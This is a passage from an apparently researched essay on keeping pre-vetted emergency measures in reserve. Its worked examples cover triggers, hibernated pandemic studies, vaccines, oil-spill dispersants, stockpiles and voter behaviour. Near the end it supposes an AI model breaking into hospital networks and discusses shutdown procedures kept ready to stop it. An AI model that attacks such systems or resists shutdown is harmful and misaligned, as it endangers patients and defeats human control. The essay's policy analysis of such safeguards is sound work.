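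In general, the share of firings that are genuine is p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f), where p is the yearly chance of a shock, c is the share of shocks that the trigger catches, and f is the share of years without a shock in which it fires. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, except that moving the trigger's threshold changes both c and f.

| Trigger | Years in which it fires | Genuine releases | Shocks missed per century |
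|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17% | 47% | 2 |
| Catches 95% of shocks | 18.5% | 51% | 0.5 |
| Fires falsely in 5% of other years | 12.5% | 64% | 2 |
| Stricter line: catches 60%, fires falsely in 3% | 8.7% | 69% | 4 |
| Rarer shock: 1% chance a year | 10.7% | 7% | 0.2 |

Good years are far more common than bad ones, so reducing false alarms raises the share of releases that are genuine more than catching extra recessions does. The last row is the most worrying. The trigger is as accurate as before, but 93% of releases are false because the shock is rare.

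The drawback of a stricter line is that the town misses twice as many recessions. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. A false alarm may do little harm if the spending is useful anyway. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent before a flood that never comes still goes to poor families. Similarly, a town that repairs a road in a good year still gets a better road. False alarms do more harm if the measure is useful only in an emergency, or if people stop taking the trigger seriously. "What a reserve costs and when it is worth it" makes the full comparison.

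The town wouldn't know these percentages very precisely. With one recession a decade, it would take about a century to see ten, and a trigger that catches eight of those ten could easily have a true rate of 60% or 95%. A designer can test a trigger on old data, but then risks repeating the insurer's mistake of fitting the past too closely.

### Preparing first and spending later

A false alarm would have done less harm under the Bangladesh plan, because its readiness trigger committed the agency only to phone calls and checks. The callers told people that they might be eligible for a future payment, and did not mention a flood. If the water had stayed low, the agency would have lost some staff time and disappointed few people.

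The town could do the same. Suppose its full release costs $1 million, including $50,000 for updating prices, checking permits and finding out which contractors are free. The first alarm works as in the original example but starts only this $50,000 of preparation. A few months later the town checks new figures, which confirm 95% of the genuine alarms and 20% of the false ones.

| Per century | One stage | Two stages |
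|---|---|---|
| False alarms that lead to preparation | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms that lead to full spending | 9 | 1.8 |
| Cost of false alarms | $9 million | $2.16 million |
| Genuine share of full releases | 47% | 81% |
| Recessions missed | 2 | 2.4 |

With two stages, the town pays for nine rounds of preparation a century ($450,000) and spends the remaining $950,000 in each of 1.8 false releases ($1.71 million). The second stage saves $6.84 million a century but misses an extra 0.4 recessions, so it is worth adding unless missing a recession costs the town more than about $17 million (6.84 ÷ 0.4). This calculation counts all money spent in a false alarm as lost. If the roads are worth having anyway, the saving and the break-even figure are both smaller.

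Because a false alarm at the first stage now wastes only a few weeks of engineers' time, the town could also lower the first threshold. It would prepare more often but catch some recessions the original trigger missed. This may be the more important advantage if missing a shock is much worse than wasting that time.

The second stage helps only if it brings new information. In Malawi, the rainfall data were correct, so checking them again would not have revealed the error, but a survey of what farmers had planted would have. A town that uses unemployment for its first trigger might check tax receipts or building permits for its second, since a mistake in the unemployment figures is unlikely to affect those too.

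A two-stage trigger also needs enough time between the warning and the harm. On the Jamuna, the agencies had a week between the readiness and activation triggers, and a few more days before the peak. In the Nepal trial, the river reached its trigger on 8 October and peaked the next day, so even the early group got its cash after the worst of the flood. Earthquakes give no usable warning, so the agency has to finish the phone calls, contracts and checks in advance and keep them up to date.

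## Whether advance vetting still holds when the shock comes

Advance vetting can fail in two ways. The approvals can go out of date, or the projects can be wrong for the shock that comes, even if their approvals are current. Road repairs prepared for a recession, for example, are no help in a pandemic that closes building sites. Upkeep, such as renewing permits every year, solves only the first problem.

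Some of the best evidence comes from health research, vaccines and oil spills, where officials approved something in advance and then had to use it. Much of this evidence comes from people judging their own preparations, so it is probably biased towards success.

### Studies kept waiting for influenza

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, British funders hurriedly funded research, but some studies finished too late to have much effect on patient care because choosing projects and getting ethical approval took too long. A study that already had funding in 2008 published its results within weeks of the first British cases.

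In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research, a government funder, therefore paid for a set of studies to use in the next pandemic. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how the teams obtained permissions, arranged data collection and ran pilots where needed, then put the studies into "hibernation" until a pandemic began.

Keeping the approvals active took steady work. Research offices at the hospitals and other sites regularly tried to close the studies, because their systems had no place for a study that was approved but not yet collecting data. Studies that had been soundly vetted also began to go out of date as technology changed. One team had designed its study around paper forms, but emergency departments were moving to electronic records. Another had built its study into a records system that family doctors were gradually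 abandoning, so it had to add a second system. A telephone survey had to deal with the growing number of homes without a landline.

Regular use helped keep the studies current. The family doctors' study ran every winter at 5 to 20 practices. A study of pregnant women had to move from paper to electronic reporting, and its team could do the programming because it had extra money to study seasonal flu. A town could likewise carry out one of its ten listed repairs each year and add a new one to the list, which would show whether the paperwork still worked.

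### What the researchers had to change in 2020

Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so approvals limited to influenza would have been useless, but the teams had been asked in 2018 to adapt their studies to other new infections. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight of the nine studies were active by the spring of 2020.

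| Study | Change for Covid-19 | Status in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of public attitudes | Nothing substantial | First to start |
| Pregnant women in hospital | Recorded Covid-19 infections | Started |
| Family doctors' referral decisions | Added telephone consultations | Under way |
| Emergency department triage | Covered all pandemic respiratory infections, and ambulances | Under way after a fast ethics review |
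| Data and samples from hospital patients | None listed | Over 3,250 patients by 31 March |
| Steroid treatment trial | Became part of RECOVERY, a larger trial | Hospitals finishing their training |
| Vaccine and drug effectiveness | Covered more people and more kinds of data | Seeking ethical and privacy permissions |
| Forecasting model | Predicted demand for intensive care | Already running before the pandemic |
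| Blood samples from the public | None, as it could not start | Not active |

The study of vaccine and drug effectiveness was only loosely "active", because it was still waiting for permission to make its changes. The letter is also unclear about the steroid trial. According to its main text, RECOVERY recruited its first patient within two weeks of the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring a pandemic on 11 March, but according to its table, hospitals were still training staff and waiting for the drugs.

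The blood study failed because of the shock itself. Its researchers had planned to collect samples through the Health Survey for England, which cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. They knew the study depended on the survey continuing during a pandemic, and the 2019 paper mentions this. Rechecking the study's own paperwork every year would not have helped, because the problem arose in a survey run by someone else.

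Eight out of nine is still impressive for studies planned around a different virus. But Simpson and colleagues were writing about their own studies, most of which had not yet produced results on Covid-19. The steroid arm is the most likely to have mattered, since RECOVERY later found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

It is harder to tell how much time hibernation saved. According to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*, the country started 95 nationally prioritised Covid-19 studies, so the great majority did not come from this reserve. The government helped the Covid-19 studies by telling research staff to put them first and by pausing the setup of other studies. A health system that can redirect its whole research workforce may need fewer dormant studies than one that can't.

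### Approving a vaccine before the strain exists

A flu vaccine has to match the strain in circulation, and nobody can know a pandemic strain before it appears. European regulators therefore checked everything else first, as the European Medicines Agency's *Pandemic report and lessons learned* (2011) explains.

A manufacturer makes a "mock-up" vaccine with the same ingredients and process that it would use in a pandemic, but with a stand-in strain to which most people have no immunity. It tests this vaccine on volunteers, and the regulator authorises it. When a pandemic begins, the manufacturer swaps in the real strain and submits data on the change. The method assumes that people's immune response to the stand-in predicts their response to the real strain, and that the side effects will be similar. Regulators had some reason to believe both assumptions, because manufacturers had been changing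 the strain in seasonal flu vaccines for decades.

By 2009 the European Union had authorised four mock-up vaccines, all of which used H5N1 bird flu, as the European Medicines Agency told the public that year. The virus that arrived in April was H1N1 swine flu. According to the agency's *Explanatory note on scientific considerations regarding the licensing of pandemic A(H1N1)v vaccines* (2009), manufacturers applied on 22 September to change the strain in three of the vaccines, the agency recommended two of them on 24 September and the third a week later, and the European Commission authorised each within days.

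The agency had already been reviewing the manufacturers' data in two-week cycles, so its work took longer than two days. The full wait was about five months from the discovery of the virus. Two other vaccines went through an emergency procedure, which cuts the assessment from 210 days to 70, and were authorised in March and June 2010. This suggests the mock-ups saved several months, although the other manufacturers may have started later. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, also listed the approach among the things that worked well.

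Vaccines could also be approved quickly without mock-ups. American and Australian regulators approved simpler swine flu vaccines, without the added ingredients that strengthen the immune response, before the European agency made its first recommendation. Everyone also had to wait for the virus strain and laboratory materials, and no approval could shorten that wait.

The change of strain went better than the agency had reason to expect. Early data suggested that one dose of the new vaccine might do as much for adults as two doses of the H5N1 version. The regulators had allowed for a new strain, but their evidence didn't match the patients well. Nearly 80% of cases were in people under 30 and only 2% in people over 65, and pregnant women were at particular risk. Manufacturers had tested the mock-ups mainly on adults, so the agency had to limit its early advice on children and pregnant women.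 It clarified the advice within a few weeks, as new trial results arrived.

The trials were too small to detect rare side effects reliably, since only about 500 to 5,000 people had taken each mock-up. If a vaccine harms one person in 20,000, a trial of 5,000 has only a 22% chance of including a case (1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22). The agency required a further safety study of 9,000 people for each vaccine once vaccination began, and a study of that size would have a 36% chance. Later research linked Pandemrix, one of the three vaccines, to narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, mainly in children and teenagers. Ordinary trials of the same size would probably have missed this too, so it is a limit of vetting in general more than of vetting early.

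The trigger for using the vaccines also caused some regret. Doctors could use them only after the WHO declared its highest pandemic phase, which depended on how widely a virus was spreading. The agency recommended a more flexible approach that would also account for how severe the disease was.

### Dispersants on the surface and at the wellhead

The American plans for oil spills were much less careful about what they left undecided. Dispersants are chemicals that break oil into droplets small enough to mix with water, which keeps oil away from beaches and marshes but exposes more underwater life to it. The official plans for the Gulf of Mexico had pre-approved spraying them on the surface, so the federal official in charge of a spill could allow it without asking anyone else.

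The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010. By 26 April, BP, the oil company responsible for the well, had sprayed 14,654 gallons of dispersant, according to *The Use of Surface and Subsea Dispersants During the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Until then, the advance approval had worked as intended.

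But the oil was coming from a wellhead 5,067 feet down. On 30 April BP asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for permission to release dispersant there, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *More dispersants research needed despite success in gulf, panel told*. No federal agency had studied releasing it at that depth, according to the drilling contractors' association IADC. Officials could not tell whether the existing approval covered it. Crews ran some tests, which the EPA halted on 7 May to wait for more results. On 15 May the EPA and the Coast Guard approved the method, on condition that BP monitor the effects.

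The decision took 15 days, during which the well kept leaking, yet this still left little time for outside advice. Fifty scientists met to discuss dispersants on 26 and 27 May, well after the approval, and broadly supported their use. The agencies could have held this meeting at any time in the previous twenty years, when companies were already taking large amounts of oil from the Gulf.

The surface approval was incomplete too, because it set no limit on how much dispersant BP could spray or for how long, although the Clean Water Act required the national plan to identify safe quantities. The required toxicity tests lasted 48 and 96 hours and used one species of fish and one of shrimp. BP used 1.84 million gallons over almost three months, 1.07 million of them on the surface. The approval therefore covered the surface spraying legally, but nobody had checked whether spraying on that scale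 was safe.

Poor data then led to wasted effort during the crisis. On 20 May the government told BP to find a less toxic dispersant, because manufacturers' figures suggested that some existed. BP replied that its current product was the best choice and that it did not have enough of most alternatives. The EPA ran its own tests, which it could have done before the spill, and eventually reported that BP's product was about as toxic as the others.

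The approval was also hard to narrow once BP was relying on it. On 26 May the government ordered the company to stop surface spraying except in rare cases. Congressman Edward Markey later counted more than 74 requests for exemptions in 48 days, and the Coast Guard had fully approved all but ten. The Coast Guard did not need to ask the EPA, which had agreed in advance.

The commission's staff concluded that the government had prepared badly but could not say that its decision to allow the dispersants was unreasonable. Early evidence suggested that the benefits might have outweighed the harm. But eleven years after the spill, GAO's *Offshore Oil Spills* (2021) found that scientists still poorly understood how effective dispersants are in the deep ocean. Advance approvals still covered only surface use, and the EPA and Coast Guard had not assessed the environmental effects of using dispersants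 at depth.

The EPA made one sensible change in July 2021, requiring the company responsible for a spill to monitor any dispersant use below the surface, and any surface use that lasts more than 96 hours or follows a very large discharge. When officials know too little to approve a response in advance, they can at least agree on what to monitor if they have to use it.

### Expired and unsuitable stockpiles

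Medical stockpiles failed in both ways in 2020. Some of the masks governments had stored had expired. Britain had built its stockpile of protective equipment for an influenza pandemic, and it contained no gowns when Covid-19 arrived. The government then had to buy equipment in a rush and incurred some of the losses described in "Whether haste makes spending worse".

Expired stock is often an easier problem to fix than having the wrong items, such as masks when gowns are needed. An expiry date may only mark how long the manufacturer has tested the product, so a new test can sometimes show that old stock is still usable. In May 2009, the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee recommended extending the shelf life of Tamiflu capsules, an influenza drug, from five years to seven.

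### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke made a more basic criticism of disaster planning in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. He argued that some plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write to convince the public and regulators that they can control a danger when they have little idea how to. His examples included plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska and for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident. Such a plan can do harm before any disaster happens if regulators allow a riskier project because they believe somebody has prepared for the worst.

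Clarke's argument applies most strongly where planners have little experience of the event. Among the cases here, the vaccine regulators could draw on decades of strain changes, while nobody had used dispersants at a leaking wellhead a mile down. The surface plans did get spraying started within days, but they came closer to fantasy when people assumed that approval for ordinary spills would also be adequate for an enormous one.

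A common reply is that planning is useful even when the plan fails, because it trains people. The 2009 vaccines partly support this. The European agency had spent years discussing its requirements with manufacturers, and it credits those talks for the companies' ability to deliver the right data on time. The talks would have helped in this way even if the mock-ups had proved useless.

But training helps only if the trained people are in charge when the shock comes. The Gulf plans left decisions on new uses of dispersants to regional teams of officials. During the spill, the heads of the national response and the EPA largely bypassed those teams and issued joint orders. Other responders complained that the EPA's staff at the scene could not make binding decisions and sometimes lacked experience with oil spills. Some of them told the commission's staff that the resulting delays had let oil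 reach the shore unnecessarily.

Exercises can reveal this sort of problem before a shock comes. The British steroid trial's team simulated activating the trial, since there would be no time for a pilot study once a pandemic began. According to Simpson and colleagues, the exercise showed that the trial needed backup plans and named deputies, including one for the chief investigator. After 2010 the Coast Guard held at least ten exercises with offshore energy companies, in which officials practised getting agreement from other agencies. GAO counts these exercises among the improvements since the spill but does not measure whether they led to faster or better decisions.

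That is decent evidence that exercises reveal specific faults, but much weaker evidence that they improve the response to a real disaster. Showing that would require comparing similar organisations with and without exercises. An exercise is probably most useful if it includes the senior people who will take over in a crisis and simulates a shock that the plan does not quite fit.

### How quickly a reserve decays

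Lapsed approvals and a poor match to the shock can together leave most of a reserve unusable. Suppose 15% of a reserve's approvals lapse each year and nobody renews them. After one year 85% are still valid, and after five years about 44% are (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). If only half of those suit the shock that arrives, about 22% of the original reserve is usable, which is about two of the town's ten road repairs.

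| Years since vetting | Still valid | Valid and suited to the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 43% |
| 3 | 61% | 31% |
| 5 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |

The 15% rate is an illustration, and the real rate depends heavily on upkeep. At 15%, only two or three of the nine British studies would have survived from 2012 to 2020. But eight did start, because their teams had kept repairing them and had begun adapting them to other diseases two years earlier.

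The calculation also assumes that projects lapse independently. But a new environmental law could invalidate all ten road repairs on the same day, so a town should expect to lose projects from its reserve several at a time.

### Re-vetting, approving methods and varying the list

A town can make its advance vetting more likely to hold when a shock comes by checking its projects more often, approving types of work instead of specific jobs, or preparing for several kinds of shock.

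Regular re-vetting limits how many projects go out of date. If the town reviews its list every two years and repairs or replaces whatever has lapsed, at least 72% of the projects are valid at any time (0.85² ≈ 0.72). If half of the projects suit the shock, 36% are usable just before a review. More frequent reviews can't raise that figure above 50%, because the other half still wouldn't suit the shock.

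Approving methods deals with fit. Suppose a broader approval raises the share that suits the shock from 50% to 80%.

| Approach | Valid | Suited to the shock | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific projects, no review for five years | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| Specific projects, reviewed every two years | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Methods, no review for five years | 44% | 80% | 35% |
| Methods, reviewed every two years | 72% | 80% | 58% |

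On these made-up figures, the two remedies help about equally, and using both is much better than using either one. The 80% would be hard to reach in some fields, but the British research system's response to Covid-19 is somewhat encouraging. *The legacy of the COVID-19 pandemic on critical care research* notes that its fast-track process also accepted trials already under way that researchers had amended to include new treatments. Such a trial already has its hospitals, staff and procedures, so only the new treatment needs a full check.

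The danger in approving a method is approving too much. The approvals for mock-up vaccines and surface dispersants both covered a method, and they differed mainly in their limits. European regulators named the one part of the vaccine that would change and required data on it before release. The Gulf plans left the amount and duration of dispersant use open and required no new check when either became extreme. An approval should therefore state what may vary, how far, and which test officials must repeat. For example, a council could approve resurfacing for any street up to a set length and cost, exclude bridges, and have an engineer inspect the chosen street before work starts. Planning for AI crises by capability, covered in "Prepared measures for an AI emergency", uses a similar idea.

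Including projects for different kinds of shock makes it less likely that a town will have nothing usable, but doesn't raise the average number of usable projects. Suppose two kinds of shock are equally likely, and nobody has reviewed a reserve of ten projects for five years, so each has a 56% chance of having become unusable. If all ten suit the same kind of shock, the town has nothing usable about half the time. If five suit each kind, it has at least one usable project about 95% of the time (1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.95). The average number of usable projects is 2.2 in both cases.

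The projects also need to depend on different things. The British studies ranged from telephone surveys to drug trials, and only one needed interviewers to visit people's homes. If all nine had relied on the Health Survey for England, its cancelled fieldwork would have stopped them all.

The best mix depends on the kind of shock. Recessions are similar enough that a town should probably put most of its effort into keeping good road repair projects up to date. Pandemics and industrial accidents vary more, so approved methods are more useful for them, if someone has tested those methods at the scale a bad case would require. Variety matters most when having nothing ready would be a disaster, because one working project may be enough to start with.

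## What a reserve costs and when it is worth it

The simplest way to judge whether one project is worth reserving is to compare its average yearly gain with its average yearly cost. The project belongs in the reserve if

q × r × s × B > u + i × v + f × C

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of the shock in any year | 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the town then uses the reserve and doesn't bypass it | 0.7 |
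| s | Chance that the project is still valid and suits the shock | 0.5 |
| B | Gain over what the town would have improvised | $2 million |
| u | Yearly upkeep | $50,000 |
| i | Interest rate | 5% |
| v | Cost of the original vetting | $200,000 |
| f | Yearly chance of a false release | 0.02 |
| C | Cost of a false release | $500,000 |

The three chances on the left multiply to 0.035, so the town would get the full $2 million gain about once in 29 years, an average of $70,000 a year. On the right, upkeep costs $50,000, lost interest on the money spent on vetting costs $10,000, and false releases cost another $10,000 on average. These costs also total $70,000, so with these made-up numbers the reserve breaks even.

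A $2 million gain from a shock that comes every ten years averages $200,000 a year before allowing for failures. Almost two-thirds of that is lost because the council may ignore the reserve, or the project may be out of date or wrong for the shock. The trigger can also fail, which lowers r. If the trigger catches 80% of shocks and the council opens the reserve seven out of eight times the trigger fires, r is 0.7 (0.8 × 0.875).

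The test favors the reserve because it counts only interest on the cost of vetting, which assumes that upkeep preserves the work forever. If the town had to redo all the vetting every ten years, that would add $20,000 a year and the reserve would lose money. B is the hardest number to estimate because it requires a guess at how badly the town would have improvised without the reserve.

### Which numbers matter most

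| Change to the example | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Shock every 5 years (q = 0.2) | $140,000 | $70,000 | +$70,000 |
| Shock every 50 years (q = 0.02) | $14,000 | $70,000 | −$56,000 |
| Project more likely to be usable (s = 0.8) | $112,000 | $70,000 | +$42,000 |
| Project less likely to be usable (s = 0.2) | $28,000 | $70,000 | −$42,000 |
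| Council nearly always uses the reserve (r = 0.9) | $90,000 | $70,000 | +$20,000 |
| Council usually bypasses it (r = 0.3) | $30,000 | $70,000 | −$40,000 |

Because q, r and s multiply together, a 10% rise in any one of them is worth the same amount. The chance of a shock varies the most, from a recession every several years to a disaster that may never come. The town can't change that chance, but it can choose which shocks to prepare for. For a shock that comes once a century, this project would need a gain of at least $20 million to break even.

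The town has the most control over s. Each ten-percentage-point increase in s is worth $14,000 a year, which gives the engineer a rough budget for reviews. Raising r is probably harder, because it means persuading a future mayor to use somebody else's list.

The same numbers help to set the trigger. In the example, missing a shock costs the town about $875,000 on average (0.875 × 0.5 × $2 million), and a false release costs $500,000. A stricter threshold is worthwhile if it prevents at least 1.75 false releases for each extra shock it misses. The stricter threshold in "How the trigger is set, and how it errs" prevents about three false releases for each extra missed shock.

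### What design really costs

A gain of $2 million is plausible only for a fairly large project. If the project costs $10 million to build, the gain would be 20% of that cost and $200,000 of vetting would be 2%. Vetting at 2% of construction cost is realistic for some work and far too low for the rest.

Liu, Hummer and colleagues (2011), in *Preliminary Engineering Cost Trends for Highway Projects*, measured what North Carolina spent on planning, environmental documents and design before putting projects out to contractors. This spending averaged 11.7% of estimated construction cost for 188 road projects and 27.8% for 461 bridge projects. They also cite a survey in which 25 state transport departments reported figures from 4% to 20%, with an average of 10.3%. Missouri's transport department (MoDOT) reported 5.3% across 1,040 projects in fiscal years 2017 to 2019, and 1.8% for its simplest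 resurfacing.

The next table puts some of these shares into the test for a $10 million project and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Type of work | Design share | Yearly interest on design | Yearly chance of a shock needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, simplest resurfacing | 1.8% | $9,000 | 10% |
| Average in the survey of states | 10.3% | $51,500 | 16% |
| North Carolina roads | 11.7% | $58,500 | 17% |
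| North Carolina bridges | 27.8% | $139,000 | 28% |

Resurfacing is by far the cheapest work to hold in reserve, which strengthens the case for small repairs. The case for bridges is stronger than it appears in the table, because preparing one took North Carolina 66 months on average. A town that starts the drawings when the recession begins will probably finish them after it ends, so having them ready saves more time, and B should be larger for bridges.

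Getting a project ready means paying for land as well as design. North Carolina's state auditor examined 292 finished projects and found that the state had spent $117.1 million on planning and design, $148.7 million on land and related costs, and $1,020.3 million on construction. Design and land together cost 26% as much as construction. Land usually keeps its value, so a town could sell it if it dropped the project, but until then the money spent on it earns nothing.

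Spending less on vetting may raise costs later. Liu and colleagues describe research on 31 Oklahoma Turnpike Authority projects, in which those with lower design fees tended to have larger increases in construction cost over the initial estimate. The sample is small and the finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to save money by reserving half-designed projects.

### Shocks that come together, and lessons learned

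The test treats each project alone, so a town with ten road repairs in reserve can't test each one and add up the results. A recession triggers all ten at once, often alongside neighbouring towns' projects, and competition for crews raises prices and lowers B.

But a dollar saved in a recession may be worth more to the town than a dollar spent on upkeep in a good year, because the town then has less tax revenue and greater needs. If the town values each dollar saved at $1.50, the gain in the example rises to $105,000 and the reserve is comfortably worthwhile.

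The test also counts staff time spent on exercises and reviews as a cost, but leaves out the value of what staff learn from them. Rehearsals, such as the one for the British steroid trial, can reveal faults worth fixing whatever shock comes. This omission makes reserves look slightly worse than they are.

### If a project is good, why wait?

A more serious omission is the cost of leaving a good project unbuilt. Suppose the $10 million scheme is worth $20 million to the town, the lowest ratio of benefits to costs that Haughwout's plan would accept. Building it now brings a net benefit of $10 million. At 5% interest, each year of delay costs the town $500,000, about seven times the yearly gain in the example. The town would therefore do better to build this project now than to hold it back for a recession.

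The objection fails for projects that are worth doing only after the shock. Nobody can test a treatment for a new virus before the virus exists, and sending flood relief to a dry village in a normal year does little that ordinary aid wouldn't do. Holding these projects until the shock delays no benefit, so they are the best candidates for a reserve, and the test applies to them unchanged.

Other projects are worth doing now but would be cheaper in a slump. If a town waits for a shock that has a yearly chance q, it keeps on average q ÷ (q + i) of the project's net value. With q at 10% and i at 5%, that is two-thirds. The saving on price has to make up for the lost third:

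| Value of the $10 million scheme | Net benefit of building now | Fall in price that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $2 million | 10% |
| $15 million | $5 million | 25% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |

In Mallery's lightship example, the price fell by 40%, so the money for three lightships eventually bought five. That fall would justify delaying the first two schemes but not the third. The true saving in a recession may be larger than the fall in price, because employing a mason who would otherwise be idle costs the economy less than his wage. Even so, the table implies that waiting suits mediocre projects best. A rule that admits only excellent projects to the reserve, as Haughwout's does, therefore admits the ones that the town should build at once.

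A reserve need not delay good projects, because towns can't afford all of them. If a council has money for six roads this year, a good seventh road has to wait whether or not it is in the reserve. Putting it in the reserve means that extra money released in a recession can get it built sooner.

This reply doesn't cover projects that the town could afford now but is delaying. A council that skips this year's pothole repairs to have a full list next year gains nothing, and the potholes get worse. An outsider can't tell such a project from the seventh road, which the town can't afford, and a town that expects a grant has an incentive to claim it can't afford either. An auditor could at least check whether the town was already spending its usual amount on roads.

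### What voters reward

A reserve can pass the test and still lose its funding, because the people who pay for upkeep may get no credit for it. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in nearly all of the 3,141 American counties. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

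Their regressions control for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election and the county's previous vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in the three years before an election was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

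They also estimated the benefit that voters were ignoring. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next one by about 0.105%, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single cycle and about $15 in all. These figures are quite uncertain, and the standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle. The figures are also averages, and the next project on the list would probably return less than the projects the government had already chosen.

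Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Relief that paid for shared work, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes. The sponsors of a reserve of road repairs may therefore get little credit even when they release it, while a reserve of cash payments might earn them more.

Later studies disagree about whether voters care about prevention. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) supports the original finding that they don't. In French municipalities, prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on local budgets but won no votes. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans and found that a majority supported spending more on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes. They also found that ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. Georgia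 Tech's summary of their work, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), gives the split as 69% for prevention and 20% for relief.

Both results could easily be true, because people may like prevention when asked about it in an interview or on a ballot, yet never hear that their president paid for a levee. Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which counts slightly against this explanation, but they had no measure of news coverage. Based on an experiment in rural Malawi, Hartmann (2023) proposes in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness* that voters instead value preparedness that works but doubt that it will.

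If voters lack information, a mayor can publicise the reserve, hold open exercises and publish the list of streets. If they doubt that preparation works, she may need to show them a project that preparation has already improved. Interest may also fade whatever she does. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys worded their questions slightly differently, but that can hardly explain the whole drop.

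### Raids in quiet years

A government raids a reserve when it takes the reserve's money, or the money for its upkeep, and spends it on something else. A well-documented case in California involves a physical stockpile, but a list of vetted projects depends on the same kind of yearly payment.

In 2006 the state bought emergency medical supplies worth $166.5 million, including three mobile hospitals, according to ABC7 News. Storing and maintaining the supplies cost $4.1 million a year and the hospitals another $1.7 million, together about 3.5% of the purchase price.

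The recession left a new governor, Jerry Brown, with a deficit of $26 billion in 2011, and the state stopped paying for both programmes. Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020) quotes an investigation that put the saving at no more than $5.8 million a year, in a budget of $129 billion. Nobody had ever used the hospitals. The Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011), an opinion piece published during the budget debate, noted that legislators of both parties had agreed to the hospital cut. It warned that unmaintained units would be "as good as useless", because staff would need time to recalibrate the equipment and replace old medicines.

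Efforts to save California's mobile field hospitals didn't last. ABC7 News' *State finds way to keep mobile field hospitals* reported a rescue after the first cut. But in March 2013 the head of the state's emergency medical agency told a Senate hearing that there was no plan to maintain them in the next fiscal year, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013). A former assemblywoman recalled in CalMatters that her bill for $2 million in upkeep passed the Assembly but went no further. When Covid-19 arrived, many Californian hospitals had to ration masks.

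By 2011 the state had already bought the stock, so the only question was whether keeping it was worth $5.8 million a year. The cut looks absurd beside the size of the state budget, but that comparison doesn't show whether the stock was worth keeping. If a pandemic or a great earthquake had a 5% chance each year, and r and s are as in the example, keeping the stock made sense if it would bring a gain of at least about $330 million in each crisis (5.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 331), twice what the state had paid for it. It might well have brought that much in 2020, when masks were so scarce, but a reasonable official in 2011 could have doubted that it would.

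In this case, a recession led the government to cut money meant for a pandemic. Upkeep is easy to cut in a bad year because nobody suffers immediately, so a reserve for one kind of disaster is most likely to lose funding while the government is struggling with another.

Even if no one raids a reserve, it can decay for lack of maintenance. In the spring of 2020, the American government had 2,109 ventilators that it couldn't use, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020). The contract to maintain the stockpile had lapsed the previous summer, and a dispute over the new contract delayed the next firm's work.

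Legal protection can make both failures less likely. A law can forbid withdrawals until the trigger is met, as many rainy-day fund laws are meant to do, or it can continue upkeep payments automatically unless the legislature votes to stop them. An ordinary law offers weak protection because the legislature can repeal it, as Pennsylvania's did with Mallery's fund in 1923. A rule in a state constitution is much harder to undo. In California, though, requiring a separate vote would probably have changed nothing, since both parties supported the cut.

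A government could instead pay for upkeep in advance. At 5% interest, the town's $50,000 a year would need an endowment of $1 million, and California's $5.8 million a year would have needed $116 million. Facing a $26 billion deficit, the state would have been more tempted to take $116 million in cash than it was to cut the $5.8 million. To protect the funding, it would have had to give the money to an independent trust or sign a long contract that was expensive to cancel.

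Strong protection can keep open reserves that should close. A town shouldn't have to keep paying for drawings of a bridge it no longer needs. One compromise is to guarantee upkeep for five years at a time and rerun the test before each renewal. The test would leave out the money already spent on vetting, since the town can't get it back.

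## Prepared measures for an AI emergency

Many emergency measures for AI are useful only after a shock, which makes them good candidates for a reserve. A government has no reason to shut down a safe AI model, but if a model began breaking into hospital networks, officials might need to stop it within hours. The reserve would hold draft laws, legal powers and shutdown procedures, which are much cheaper to keep than bridge designs.

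Most people who want these measures ready are thinking of a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to change what governments or companies are willing to do, but not an irreversible catastrophe. For a short time afterwards, a legislature might pass laws, good or bad, that had no chance before.

### The case for drafting early

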